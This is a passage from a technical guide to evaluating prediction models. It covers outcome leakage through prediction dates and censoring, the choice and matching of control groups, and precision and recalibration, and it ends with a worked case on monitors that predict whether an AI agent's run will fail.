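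Jin and colleagues' data suggest that this matters. They tested their model on University of Michigan records and then adapted it to them. In those records, the median length was one year for cases and five years for the whole sample, five sixths of which were controls. (The article's text says that controls had shorter records in all the datasets, but its table contradicts this.) At a six-month gap, the original model scored 0.711 on the Michigan patients. After further training on Michigan records, with laboratory results added, it scored 0.927. The researchers credit the adaptation and the laboratory results, and these may well have helped. But the further training would also have let the model learn that a short history meant cancer. A baseline that scores patients by record length alone would help to separate these explanations and would be very easy to run.

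Some researchers set the controls' prediction date further back from the end of their records because, like Placido and colleagues, they worry about undiagnosed cancers. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* put the prediction date 12 months before diagnosis for cases and 24 months before the last recorded condition for controls. The worry is sensible, but the rule required every control, but no case, to remain in the records for two years after the prediction date, and nobody could have known on that date who would.

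*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for sepsis by testing the same neural networks with controls dated in two ways. The first used each control's record up to its last available entry, at discharge or on the seventh day. The second paired each control at random with a septic patient and assigned it that patient's time from admission to onset. On MIMIC-IV, the second method lowered the AUROC by 0.14 when patients were scored six hours before onset, and by 0.06 when they were scored every hour. Patients in their last hours before discharge are usually stable, so a model can easily recognise them as low-risk.

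On records from intensive-care units in Berlin, the switch made almost no difference to either figure. The test six hours before onset gave a lower AUROC there (0.61) than hourly scoring (0.67). Counting back from the event can therefore also understate a model's accuracy, and the direction of the error depends on the hospital.

Xie and colleagues also gave controls cut-off dates borrowed from cases, and their event-anchored AUROC was still 0.15 higher than their cohort AUROC. Borrowing dates makes record lengths comparable, but leaves every case at the same distance from its event.

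In *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark, CAREBench, that takes one prediction time from each hospital episode. They sample these times so that time since admission has a similar distribution among cases and controls, to stop models from learning that a longer history means a healthier patient.

However, the sampling may remove real information. Most of the sepsis cases in one of their datasets met the criteria within two hours of admission. A nurse knows how long a patient has been in the department, and a model in use would have that information too, so if the risk really is highest at the start, the model should be allowed to use it. Equalising the lengths is a good way to find out how much a model relies on them, but Keoliya and colleagues did not report results without it, so the size of the effect on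 their tasks is unknown.

### When the end of data collection gives the answer away

Dates can leak the outcome even if nobody counts back from an event. A developer might want to predict cancer within five years from 1,000 mammograms taken in January 2018 and 1,000 taken in January 2024, using data that end in January 2026. If 1% of the women develop cancer each year, the 2018 group supplies 50 cases and 950 controls, and the 2024 group supplies 20 cases so far. Nobody knows whether the other 980 women will stay free of cancer for five years, so the developer leaves them out, and every remaining 2024 mammogram belongs to a case.

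Every 2024 mammogram that remains in the test is now a case. A model that flags every image from 2024 therefore flags 20 of the 70 cases and no controls. Its AUROC is 0.64, although it uses no information about anyone's health.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*, call this administrative-cutoff leakage and demonstrated it on 25,511 real mammograms taken between 2013 and 2020. Their outcome data at first also stopped in August 2020. They later extended the follow-up to August 2025 and trained a new model on the same images. The table shows the AUROC of two predictors, one using only the date of the mammogram and the other using only the image.

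| Horizon | Date only, follow-up to 2020 | Image model, follow-up to 2020 | Date only, follow-up to 2025 | Image model, follow-up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 3 years | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

With the short follow-up, the image model seemed to get better the further ahead it had to predict, but with the longer follow-up it had the same modest accuracy at every horizon. Scanners and procedures change over the years, so an image can reveal its date even when the model isn't given it. A separate network trained to tell the year from the image reached an AUROC of 0.83. Medical records can also reveal their dates, for example through diagnosis codes, which changed to a new edition in the United States in October 2015.

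Xu and colleagues recommend that a test of an n-year prediction have at least n years of possible follow-up after its latest input. If the data end too soon, the developer can drop the most recent records or claim a shorter horizon. In simulations where the inputs contained the date but no information about risk, a five-year model had an AUROC of 0.73. Extending the follow-up or dropping the recent records lowered it to 0.50. Reweighting the records, a standard statistical correction, lowered it only to 0.70, because weighting cannot supply controls that are missing from the data.

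Dropping recent records was not always enough. In a second simulation, recent patients without the event also had fewer documented check-ups, as often happens in practice. Extending the follow-up lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.51, but dropping recent records lowered it only to 0.63.

Before training a model, a developer can test for this problem by using the record date alone as a score, as in the table. A high AUROC is a warning but not proof of leakage, since the disease may really have become more common. The developer can check this by comparing event rates across years with complete follow-up.

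### Dates that anyone could know on the day

The simplest remedy is a cohort test, which can start from a calendar date, such as 1 January, or from a milestone, such as a 50th birthday, an admission or the decision to operate. *Design matters in patient-level prediction* describes this design as centred on the date when a patient meets the entry criteria. A patient's last visit is not a suitable starting point, because nobody knows at the time that it is the last.

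When a milestone recurs, the developer has to choose which occurrence to use. Xie and colleagues picked one asthma visit at random for each patient, because always taking the earliest or the latest would favour one stage of the disease. They also ignored attacks in the first 30 days after the visit, which might have belonged to the episode that prompted it.

A fixed date catches people at whatever stage they have reached, so the sample may include few people at some stages. Yuan and colleagues accept this because the model's users will also see people at whatever stage they have reached. The bigger drawback is that a fixed date yields few cases. In *Cohort Versus Nested Case-Control Design for Prediction Models of Rare Outcomes*, Fan, Azadnajafabad and colleagues (2026) predicted cancers of the digestive tract in younger adults. Their cohorts held 256,854 to 415,529 patients, of whom only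 0.12% to 0.17%, or roughly 300 to 700 people, developed the cancer within two years.

**Scoring repeatedly** uses more data from each patient and suits models that run continuously. The developer scores each person every hour, day or month and checks each score against what happened within the prediction horizon. Training has to cover the whole period too. Sherman and colleagues found that a model trained only on the 12th hour of the stay had an AUROC of 0.821 when run throughout the stay, compared with 0.882 for a model trained on many time points.

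Patients with long stays contribute more scores and can dominate the result. Do and colleagues weighted the scores so that every patient counted equally. Sherman and colleagues drew six examples at random from each patient for training, which raised the AUROC for death from 0.882 to 0.900.

The developer also has to decide how to calculate one result from many scores per person. In the marker example, a clinic that checked everyone monthly would flag every case two to three months ahead. Counting each person once, by their highest score before the event, gives an AUROC of 1.0. Counting every monthly score in the year before the event separately gives 0.625 again, because three quarters of those scores come too early to show the marker. The first figure measures whether the clinic will catch a patient at all, and the second measures how informative a single check is.

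Taking the highest score makes length of stay a problem again, because a longer stay gives the model more chances to produce a high score by accident. Do and colleagues found that borrowing the controls' end times from cases raised the AUROC based on the highest score by 0.04 on MIMIC-IV and by 0.08 in Berlin. Sherman and colleagues' figures for repeated predictions of death also use the highest score, so survivors with long stays may have lowered them.

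A model should be tested at the times when it would be used. Lauritsen and colleagues also scored patients only when staff did a routine early-warning assessment, and the best algorithm reached 0.779. Sherman and colleagues tried predicting potassium whenever a doctor ordered a test, and the AUROC was only 0.738, since doctors tend to order a test when they suspect a change. Both designs are legitimate because staff know on the day that the assessment or order has taken place.

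**Counting back a random distance** from the event, drawn separately for each case, is a compromise for developers who have little more than the cases' own records. Yuan and colleagues add a condition that the longest possible look-back plus the length of the observation window must exceed the time it takes to go from healthy to diseased. They illustrate this with Henry Whitehead's survey of what victims of London's 1854 cholera outbreak drank in the one to ten days before they died. Cholera develops within five days, so the survey covered its whole course. Typhoid can take 30 days, so the same survey of a typhoid outbreak would have missed the time when many victims drank the water.

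The range of gaps should also match the horizon over which the model is claimed to predict. In the marker example, a random gap between 0 and 12 months leaves a quarter of the cases with the marker and gives 0.625, the same as the cohort test. A random gap between 0 and 2 months gives 1.0, the same as the fixed one-month gap. Controls still need their own dates even when the cases' gaps are randomised.

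### When event-anchored training is acceptable

The developer already knows the outcomes in the training set, and may use them to choose training examples if the model then does well on a test whose examples were chosen without using outcomes. Event-anchored training is attractive when events are rare, because every case in the database can contribute an example, whatever its date.

The evidence on whether anchoring training examples on the event works is mixed. It did worse than cohort training on both of Sherman and colleagues' tasks and in the childbirth experiment. Fan and colleagues trained models with two cohort designs and five designs that took ten controls for each case, then compared their areas under the precision-recall curve on a later cohort that resembled real use. A simple linear method did best with cohort training (0.068), while XGBoost (0.086) and a neural network (0.070)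 did best with examples anchored on the diagnosis. Flexible algorithms may be better at using the extra cases, but in the childbirth experiment anchoring reduced a recurrent network's performance more than logistic regression's, so a developer has to try both kinds of training and compare them on a cohort test.

Models trained this way also need *recalibration*, which adjusts their predicted risks to match how often the event happens. In Fan and colleagues' training sets, which had ten controls per case, about 9% of patients had cancer, compared with fewer than 0.2% in the cohorts, and the models greatly overestimated risk in the later cohort. To correct this, the researchers used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an observed frequency without reversing the order of any two patients. The models then ranked patients about as well as before, and their predicted risks were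 much closer to the observed rates, though some error remained.

An event-anchored test can still help describe a disease. Repeating it with several gaps between the cut-off and the event shows roughly when a signal appears, and Do and colleagues consider it useful for comparing how far ahead different models can predict.

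## Choosing and matching the control group

After checking the inputs and setting the prediction dates, a developer still has to choose which units without the event to include in the test. When the event is rare, there are far more of these controls than the test needs. If 100 of 10,000 patients develop a disease, the uncertainty in the difference between the two groups' average scores depends roughly on 1/100 + 1/(number of controls). That sum is 0.0101 with all 9,900 controls and 0.0125 with 400, so including the other 9,500 would narrow the margin of error by only about 10%. If the model needs a scan or a costly blood test for each person, it makes sense to leave out those 9,500.

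Sampling controls does not distort measured accuracy if the sampling is random. In *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008) started from 1,295 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, 289 of whom had one. They kept all 289 cases and randomly drew one to four controls per case from the other 1,006 patients, repeating the draw 100 times at each ratio. On average, the samples gave the same accuracy as the full group for both a blood test and a measurement of calf swelling. Epidemiologists call this a *nested* case-control design because the controls come from the same known group as the cases.

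Accuracy can go wrong when researchers pick controls by some other rule, and the most common rule is matching.

### How matching works and what it is for

In a *matched case-control design*, researchers usually proceed like this:

1. They find every case and note the date of its event.
2. For each case, they look for people without the event who share chosen characteristics, such as age and sex.
3. They draw a fixed number of these people, often between one and ten, and give them the case's date.
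4. They drop any case that has too few matches.

Dropping cases that lack enough matched controls can remove most of the data. In *Design matters in patient-level prediction*, Jenna Reps and colleagues rebuilt a published dementia model on American insurance claims. The published design matched each case to four controls of the same age and sex who had visited a doctor within 30 days of the case's date. Only 11,016 of 118,694 cases (9%) had four such controls, and a result for those cases may not hold for the rest.

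Epidemiologists devised matching to study what causes a disease, not how well a score predicts it. Suppose smokers drink more coffee than other people. People with lung cancer will then have drunk more coffee than controls, even if coffee is harmless, because more of them smoke. Smoking is a *confounder*, a factor linked to both the suspected cause and the disease. Comparing each case with controls who smoke as much is one way to remove the effect of smoking from the comparison.

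Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues (1992), in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies*, list this "deconfounding" as one of three principles, along with making all comparisons within the same population and measuring exposures with equal accuracy in cases and controls. Matching alone is not enough, because it can introduce confounding that did not exist before, as Pearce (2015) warns in *Analysis of matched case-control studies*. Controls who smoke as much as the cases also drink more coffee than the general population, so the link between coffee and cancer will look too weak unless the analysis adjusts for smoking.

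Smoking is one of the best predictors of lung cancer, so someone who wants to predict the disease has no reason to remove smoking from the model. If the controls are matched to the cases on smoking, however, it predicts nothing in the test, because both groups smoke equally.

### Controls that are too easy to tell from cases

Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. Cases average 1.5. People with other illnesses average 1, because they share some symptoms with the cases, and healthy volunteers average 0. If we draw one case and one control at random, the difference between their scores also follows a bell curve. Its mean is d, the distance between the two groups' averages, and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2. The case ranks higher whenever the difference is above zero, so

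AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Against the ill controls, d is 0.5 and the AUROC is 0.64. Against the healthy volunteers, d is 1.5 and the AUROC is 0.86. The model and the cases are the same in both tests.

The relevant AUROC depends on who the model will score. A hospital that runs it on patients with symptoms should expect 0.64. A programme that screens the public will score both ill and healthy people, and if 30% of its controls are ill, its AUROC will be 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.86 = 0.79. Healthy volunteers are poor controls mainly when a model is meant to help doctors decide between several possible illnesses.

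Leaving out borderline cases also inflates accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan gave the example of an autism study that did this. Suppose half the cases are clear, with an average score of 2, half are borderline, with an average of 0.5, and controls average 0. The AUROC is 0.92 for the clear cases, 0.64 for the borderline ones and 0.78 for all of them, so a researcher who drops the borderline half reports 0.92. According to *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course text from the University of California, San Francisco, researchers who collect the sick and the well separately tend to end up with clear-cut examples of both because they don't begin with people whose status is unknown.

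A control matched on age and sex may never see a doctor, so a model may only have to tell a full record from an empty one. Reps and colleagues faced this problem when they rebuilt a second published model, for type 2 diabetes. The original researchers had excluded people with no visits or only routine ones, and Reps and colleagues approximated this by requiring at least three recorded conditions.

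The choice of controls can inflate accuracy outside medicine too. Suppose a developer wants to detect depression from social media posts. The cases are 1,000 people who have written that a doctor diagnosed them with it, and the controls are 1,000 random accounts matched on age and sex. People who announce a diagnosis tend to post a lot, while many random accounts are nearly silent. If 90% of the cases and 30% of the controls have more than 100 posts, a rule that flags anyone with more than 100 has an AUROC of (1 + 0.90 − 0.30)/2 = 0.80, even though it ignores what the posts say.

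Requiring 100 posts from everyone would remove that clue, but the cases would still be people who are willing to write about their mental health, so a model could do well by looking for words such as "therapist". A website that wants to offer help has a harder task. Its model must separate depressed users from those who write about grief, exams or a bad week, and must also find depressed users who never mention a diagnosis.

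**Matching on data from after the event.** The rule of three recorded conditions counted conditions recorded between January 2008 and November 2012, so for a patient diagnosed in 2009 it included more than two years of records from after the diagnosis. This probably did little damage here, because three is a low threshold and the rule removed only 952 cases, but the damage can be serious when cases and controls are matched more closely on such a count.

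Suppose a database covers four years and a patient gets a diagnosis at the end of the second. She has 10 records before it and 30 after it, because treatment brings more visits. A researcher who matches on total records picks a control with 40 spread evenly over the four years. By the date of the diagnosis, the control had 20 records. If most pairs look like this, a model can find the case by choosing the person with fewer records up to that date. In practice, that rule would probably select the wrong people, since people close to a diagnosis usually have more records than others. The researcher should have matched on the number of records up to the prediction date.

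### What reviews of diagnostic tests found

Medical researchers have estimated the effect of control selection by comparing many studies of the same test. They usually measure accuracy with the *diagnostic odds ratio*, which compares the odds of a positive result among cases with the odds among controls:

DOR = [T/(1 − T)] / [F/(1 − F)]

where T is the true positive rate, which doctors call *sensitivity*, and F is the false positive rate. They call 1 − F the *specificity*. A test that is right for 80% of cases and 80% of controls has a DOR of 4/0.25 = 16.

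Lijmer and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, analysed 184 studies containing 218 evaluations of tests. Evaluations that used diseased people and a separate control group had a diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) 3.0 times as high as those that used patients from ordinary practice (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). This was the largest effect they report for any design flaw. If the test that is right 80% of the time in both groups had a DOR three times as high, it would be right 87% of the time in both, and its AUROC would rise from 0.80 to 0.87.

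Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the analysis on 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses (which pool studies of one question), none of which Lijmer had used. Case-control studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had a DOR 4.9 times as high as studies of ordinary patients. For other case-control studies, the DOR was 1.1 times as high.

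The difference fits the example of ill and healthy controls, but there is little evidence for it. Only five studies used severe cases and healthy controls, so the interval around 4.9 runs from 0.6 to 37.3. They came from two meta-analyses, and the inflation was severe in one, of a laboratory test for certain bacterial infections, and much smaller in the other, of a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The interval around 1.1, from 0.4 to 3.4, does not rule out an effect as large as Lijmer's. Both reviews also compare different studies, so some of the differences between them may have other causes.

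Some later reviews of single tests found little or no effect:

- *Sepsis.* *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* pooled trials of a blood marker. The AUROC was 0.90 in six trials that included healthy people among the controls and 0.85 in four trials whose controls all had severe inflammation without an infection. The reviewers did not test whether the difference was significant.
- *Hip disease.* *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* covers programs that look for dying bone in scans of the hip. The pooled AUROC was 0.96 in eight studies with healthy controls and 0.97 in four studies whose controls had other diseases.
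- *Tuberculosis of the spine.* *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reports no material change after the reviewers left out four of nine studies, those with controls whom nobody had suspected of the disease. Specificity in the remaining five was 0.99.

The tuberculosis result occurred because the test detects the bacterium's genetic material, which is absent from both healthy people and people with other back problems. Control selection matters most for scores that also rise with other illnesses. This probably includes scores from most models built on routine medical records, because people with any illness have more visits, drugs and abnormal results.

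Choosing a narrow group of patients can also make a test look worse than it is. Rutjes and colleagues found that studies that selected patients by referral for the test had about half the DOR of studies that selected them by symptoms (0.5, interval 0.3 to 0.9). They suspect that patients who almost certainly have the disease skip the test and those who almost certainly don't are never referred, which leaves the cases that are hard to diagnose.

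Comparing very ill patients with healthy people is still useful in the first trials of a new test, because a marker that cannot tell the two groups apart is not worth studying further. *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2005), by several of the same researchers, accepts the comparison at this stage, but adds that a study of how well the test works in practice should closely imitate a study of ordinary patients.

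### Matching can also hide accuracy

Matching on age makes the task harder for any model that uses age. Suppose cases are on average 1 standard deviation older than controls, and a blood marker unrelated to age is 0.7 standard deviations higher in cases. Two independent signals combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle, so the best combination separates the groups by √(1² + 0.7²) = 1.22 standard deviations. The formula for bell curves then gives these AUROCs:

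| Inputs | Controls not matched | Controls matched on age |
|---|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Marker alone | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Age and marker | 0.81 | 0.69 |

A developer who tested the full model against matched controls would report an AUROC of 0.69, although the model's AUROC in the population is 0.81. The table shows that matching also overstates the marker's contribution about fourfold. Adding the marker to age raises the AUROC by 0.05 in the population but by 0.19 in the matched sample, because after matching, age is no better than chance at telling cases from controls.

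Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012), in *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, measured both errors in simulations and in data on critically ill patients. Matching understated the accuracy of the marker alone and overstated the improvement from adding it to known risk factors by a factor of 2 to 10. Matching understates a marker's accuracy when the marker is correlated with the matching factor, but the marker in the table is not correlated with it.

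They also found examples in which matching reversed the ranking of two markers. Suppose marker A tends to rise with age and is 0.9 standard deviations higher in cases, but 0.6 of that is only because cases are older. Used alone in the population, marker A has an AUROC of 0.74, better than the 0.69 of marker B, which is independent of age. Against age-matched controls, marker A's difference shrinks to 0.3 standard deviations and its AUROC falls to 0.58, while marker B's stays at 0.69. Marker B is therefore the better choice for a clinic that already takes age into account, but a clinic that will use one marker alone should choose marker A, despite the matched result.

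In *Evaluation of a prediction model for colorectal cancer*, Birks, Bankhead and colleagues (2017) used British patients to test a score that an Israeli company had built from age, sex and ordinary blood counts. They scored 5,141 patients 18 to 24 months before a diagnosis of colorectal cancer and about 2.2 million patients without one. The AUROC was 0.776, but cases were on average 72.7 years old and controls 60.5. When the researchers matched each case with 100 controls of the same sex and age, with a blood test from the same year, the AUROC fell to 0.583.

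Birks and colleagues conclude that most of the score's predictive power comes from age. The AUROC of 0.776 better indicates how well the score would rank patients in a general practice, and the 0.583 indicates that blood counts add only a little among people of the same age. A health service choosing between this score and an age limit would also want the AUROC of age alone in the same patients.

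Mueller and Rauh found a similar pattern in forecasts of war. When they looked only at countries that had long been at peace, which works much like matching on the past, a country's history of conflict predicted war no better than chance.

### When matching is the right choice

Matching is useful when the model should get no credit for the matching factor. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) simulates a marker that is equally accurate at two medical centres, but controls at one centre have higher values, perhaps because of a different laboratory. When 83% of the subjects at that centre and 36% at the other were cases, combining the data made the marker look too accurate, because a high value partly indicated that a subject came from the centre with the larger share of cases. The same reasoning justifies comparing runs of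 the same task when a model predicts which of an AI agent's runs will fail.

Balancing the two centres at 50% cases each only partly solved the problem. The combined data now made the marker look less accurate than it was at either centre, because the difference between the centres acted as noise. Janes and Pepe, in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, therefore consider it essential to adjust the analysis for the factors used in matching. One way is to compare each case only with controls at the same centre, or of the same age. For marker A, this would raise the matched AUROC from 0.58 to 0.60.

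As Janes and colleagues point out, the adjusted figure is only the probability that a case ranks above a control with the same characteristics, and doctors don't have to pick the sick person out of such a pair.

Matching can also save money. Janes and Pepe found that it is often the most efficient way to choose controls according to their characteristics. In simulations, Bansal and Pepe (2013), *Estimating improvement in prediction with matched case-control designs*, found that matching made estimates of most performance measures more precise, though the gain was smaller with more controls per case. Fan, Feng and colleagues say that to get these gains, researchers must also have data on the matching factors in the population and use nonstandard methods to apply the results to it.

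### Two published models on ordinary patients

Reps and colleagues tested both of their rebuilt models in conditions close to real use. They used the models to score millions of people at their first visit to a doctor in a later period and recorded who developed the disease within three years. For comparison, they trained new models with a cohort design that started from a visit.

| Model | AUROC on its own held-out data | AUROC on later visits | Average predicted risk | Observed risk |
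|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, matched case-control | 0.657 | 0.560 | 23.95% | 0.84% |
| Dementia, cohort | 0.944 | 0.897 | 0.70% | 0.84% |
| Diabetes, matched case-control | 0.833 | 0.733 | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| Diabetes, cohort | 0.742 | 0.727 | 1.6% | 2.8% |

The researchers attribute the dementia model's low AUROC to matching its controls on age and sex, which kept it from learning that dementia is a disease of old age. Among people aged 80 to 84, the two dementia models had almost equal AUROCs, 0.629 and 0.631. Among people aged 40 to 44, the cohort model was clearly better, at 0.699 against 0.604 for the matched model. But the cohort model also used more recent information, from the year before the visit, while the matched model used records from two to three years before the diagnosis, so age may not explain the whole difference.

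The diabetes controls were matched to cases on location and period of insurance but not age, so that model kept age as an input. On later visits it ranked patients as well as the cohort model did, but its score on its own test had been 0.10 too high. One likely reason is that the inputs ran up to the day before diagnosis and included sugar in the urine, which may be a symptom of undiagnosed diabetes. Another is that the controls had to stay free of diabetes until the end of November 2012, which for some was years after their assigned date.

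Matched data can therefore produce a good model, as long as the matching leaves the important predictors in, but the AUROC on matched data is a poor guide to model quality. By that measure, the cohort model scored 0.944 and the matched model 0.657 for dementia, while for diabetes they scored 0.742 and 0.833. A developer would have picked the right design for dementia but had no reason to think the two diabetes models were equally good. Reps and colleagues recommend testing every case-control model on a cohort and recalibrating it.

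### Precision at the real base rate

Even perfectly random controls leave one figure wrong. Unlike the AUROC, precision depends on how many controls there are per case. If a model flags a share T of the cases and F of the controls, and the base rate is π, then

precision = Tπ / [Tπ + F(1 − π)]

If a model has a sensitivity (T) of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, its false positive rate (F) is 0.10. In a sample with one control per case (π = 0.5), its precision is 0.40/0.45 = 0.89. In a population with a base rate of 1%, its precision is 0.008/0.107 = 0.07. Out of 10,000 people in that population, the model flags 80 of the 100 cases and 990 of the 9,900 controls, so 80 of the 1,070 people it flags are cases.

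Birks and colleagues applied the colorectal cancer score to about 600,000 patients who had a blood test in 2012, of whom 0.4% received a diagnosis within two years. At a specificity of 99.5%, the score flagged 280 patients with cancer and 2,893 without, a precision of 8.8%. The same sensitivity and specificity in a sample with one control per case would give a precision of about 96%.

A researcher who knows what share of the controls was sampled can calculate the full group's precision from the sample. In Biesheuvel and colleagues' study, the blood test was positive in 271 of the 289 patients with a clot and, on average, in 178 of 289 sampled controls, which gives a precision of 0.60. But the 289 controls were drawn from 1,006 people, so each should count 3.48 times. Precision is then 271/(271 + 3.48 × 178) = 0.30, the same as in the full group.

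When researchers match controls, or when people enter and leave a study at different times, each control needs to be weighted by the inverse of its chance of entering the sample. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, tested this weighting with a breast-cancer model and 4,377 women in Rotterdam, 163 of whom developed the disease within ten years. Among all the women, there were 1.69 times as many cancers as the model predicted. In samples of 163 cases and 163 controls, there were 18.38 times as many, which would make a moderately miscalibrated model look useless. Weighting brought the ratio back to 1.68.

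The C-index, a measure of ranking, also fell, from 0.65 to 0.61, and weighting restored it. The C-index resembles the AUROC but also compares pairs of cases by which of them fell ill first. Pairs of cases make up about a third of all the pairs compared in a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, but only about 2% in the whole cohort, which probably explains much of the fall. Matching on the women's other risk factors made the errors larger, and weighting corrected those too.

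### Correcting predicted risks

A model trained on a sample with many cases overestimates risk. The dementia model's average prediction, 24%, was close to the share of cases in its training data. A predicted risk is easier to correct when expressed as odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a risk of p.

The odds that a person is a case are the product of two numbers. One is the odds in the group as a whole, meaning the number of cases per control. The other is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more common that person's features are among cases than among controls. Random sampling of controls changes the odds in the group and leaves the likelihood ratio alone, so the correction replaces the sample's odds with the population's. In logarithms:

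corrected log-odds = predicted log-odds − ln(odds in the sample) + ln(odds in the population)

Suppose a model trained with one control per case predicts a risk of 0.90, and the base rate is 1%. The predicted log-odds are ln(9) = 2.20, the sample's are ln(1) = 0, and the population's are ln(1/99) = −4.60. Subtracting the sample's log-odds from the prediction and adding the population's gives 2.20 − 0 − 4.60 = −2.40, a risk of 0.08. The correction subtracts the same amount from every patient's log-odds, so it leaves their ranking and the AUROC unchanged. It could bring the dementia model's average predicted risk close to the observed 0.84%, but the model's AUROC on later visits would still be 0.560.

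The correction assumes that the sampled controls are representative of everyone without the event. If they are not, the likelihood ratio is also wrong, and adjusting for the base rate cannot fix it. In the example with ill and healthy controls, a patient with a score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of 29 against healthy volunteers but only 2.4 against people with other illnesses. If the hospital's patients have a 1% base rate, a model trained on healthy volunteers gives this patient a corrected risk of 23%, while the true risk is 2.4%.

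Matched controls also violate the assumption, but researchers can correct for this if they know the base rate for each matched group. When each case has one control of the same age, the controls of each age are a random sample of people of that age, so researchers can apply the correction separately at each age. If the base rate is 5% at age 80 and 0.1% at age 50, a predicted risk of 0.90 becomes 0.32 for an 80-year-old and 0.009 for a 50-year-old, whereas a single correction would give both the same risk.

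### A rule for choosing controls

Controls should be a random sample of the units that the model would score on the prediction date and that do not have the event within the horizon. Before looking at outcomes, a developer can list every unit the model would score. For a cancer model, the list might contain every patient over 50 registered with a practice on 1 January who has never had the cancer. For a forecast of war, it might contain every country at peace in the month of the forecast. Wacholder (1992) similarly advises that, in studies of causes, a simple random sample from such a list is enough when one exists.

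The list of potential controls should include people who are hard to classify, such as those with similar illnesses, borderline symptoms or sparse records, in the same proportions as in the population the model will score. Developers can exclude people with sparse records if the model will not score them, provided that the exclusion rule uses only data from before the prediction date and also applies to cases.

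For tests that need blood or tissue, *Pivotal evaluation of the accuracy of a biomarker used for classification* describes a way to follow this rule at reasonable cost. Researchers collect samples from a group relevant to the intended use before anyone knows the outcomes. Later they choose cases and controls at random from that group, and laboratory staff analyse the samples without knowing which came from cases.

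To find out how much a model predicts beyond age alone, a developer can measure its accuracy among people of the same age within the random sample, and report that figure beside the overall accuracy. If the only available data have matched controls and no record of the population they came from, the developer can still train on them, but should collect a separate random sample for testing.

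## A worked case: predicting whether an AI agent's run will fail

An AI *agent* is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly taking an action, such as running a command, editing a file or searching a database, and reading the result before choosing its next action. One action with its result is a *turn* (some papers say step or round), and one complete attempt at a task is a *run*. A *prefix* is the part of a run seen so far. In a test of failure prediction, a failed run is a case, a successful run is a control, and the turn at which a monitor makes its prediction is the prediction date.

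Agents fail often enough that an early warning would be useful. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites failure rates of 41% to 86.7% across seven agent systems. An operator warned of a likely failure could stop the run to save computing time, ask a person for help or change the agent's approach. Some failures are also easy to miss afterwards. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies runs in which the agent stops before finishing, raises no error and ends with a fluent message.

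Published AUROCs for monitors are often between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspected that part of this accuracy comes from recognising hard tasks, which does not tell an operator whether a particular run is going wrong.

### Four collections of repeated attempts

To separate the two, they needed data in which the same model had tried the same task several times. They used four public collections.

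| Collection | Models | Tasks | Runs | Failed | Model–task pairs with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 3 | 3,591 | 80,036 | 83.3% | 22.0% |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | 1 | 6,306 | 67,074 | 52.1% | 27.6% |
| LiveClawBench (assistant tasks in ten domains) | 17 | 134 | 6,834 | 58.2% | 21.9% |
| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | 2 | 500 | 10,000 | not given | 40.6% and 34.8% |

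Some of their predictors use no information about what the agent did during the run. The most accurate of these, the *difficulty oracle*, scores each run by how often the same model failed the same task. It is the history-only baseline applied to tasks. When they calculated its AUROC over all runs, they left each run's own outcome out of the rate so that the outcome wasn't used to predict itself. A more practical version uses only the software bug's description and the project's name.

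Other predictors use features of the first few turns, including the length of the messages, the number of error words, how often the agent repeats itself and how many different tools it uses. The researchers trained logistic regression and gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) on these features, and kept all runs of a task together in either the training or the test data. They also tested monitors that other teams had published, and *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text.

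### Why checkpoints should count turns

Suppose a monitor scores every run a quarter of the way through, which is turn 3 of a 12-turn run and turn 20 of an 80-turn run. Any input that reflects the number of turns so far then reveals the run's final length, which is four times that number. Final length is often related to failure, but nobody knows it while the agent is still working. Record length can leak the outcome in medical data in much the same way.

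Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this leak with Automata, a published monitor that turns a run into a path through a small set of states. The version they rebuilt from its description roughly matched the published AUROC on complete SWE-agent runs (0.806 against 0.799). Its AUROC was 0.630 when scored a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.566 when scored at a fixed turn with a similar number of turns available. The final length alone scored 0.614, so much of the difference probably came from the leaked length. The researchers therefore set all their own checkpoints by turn count.

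### Runs that end before the checkpoint

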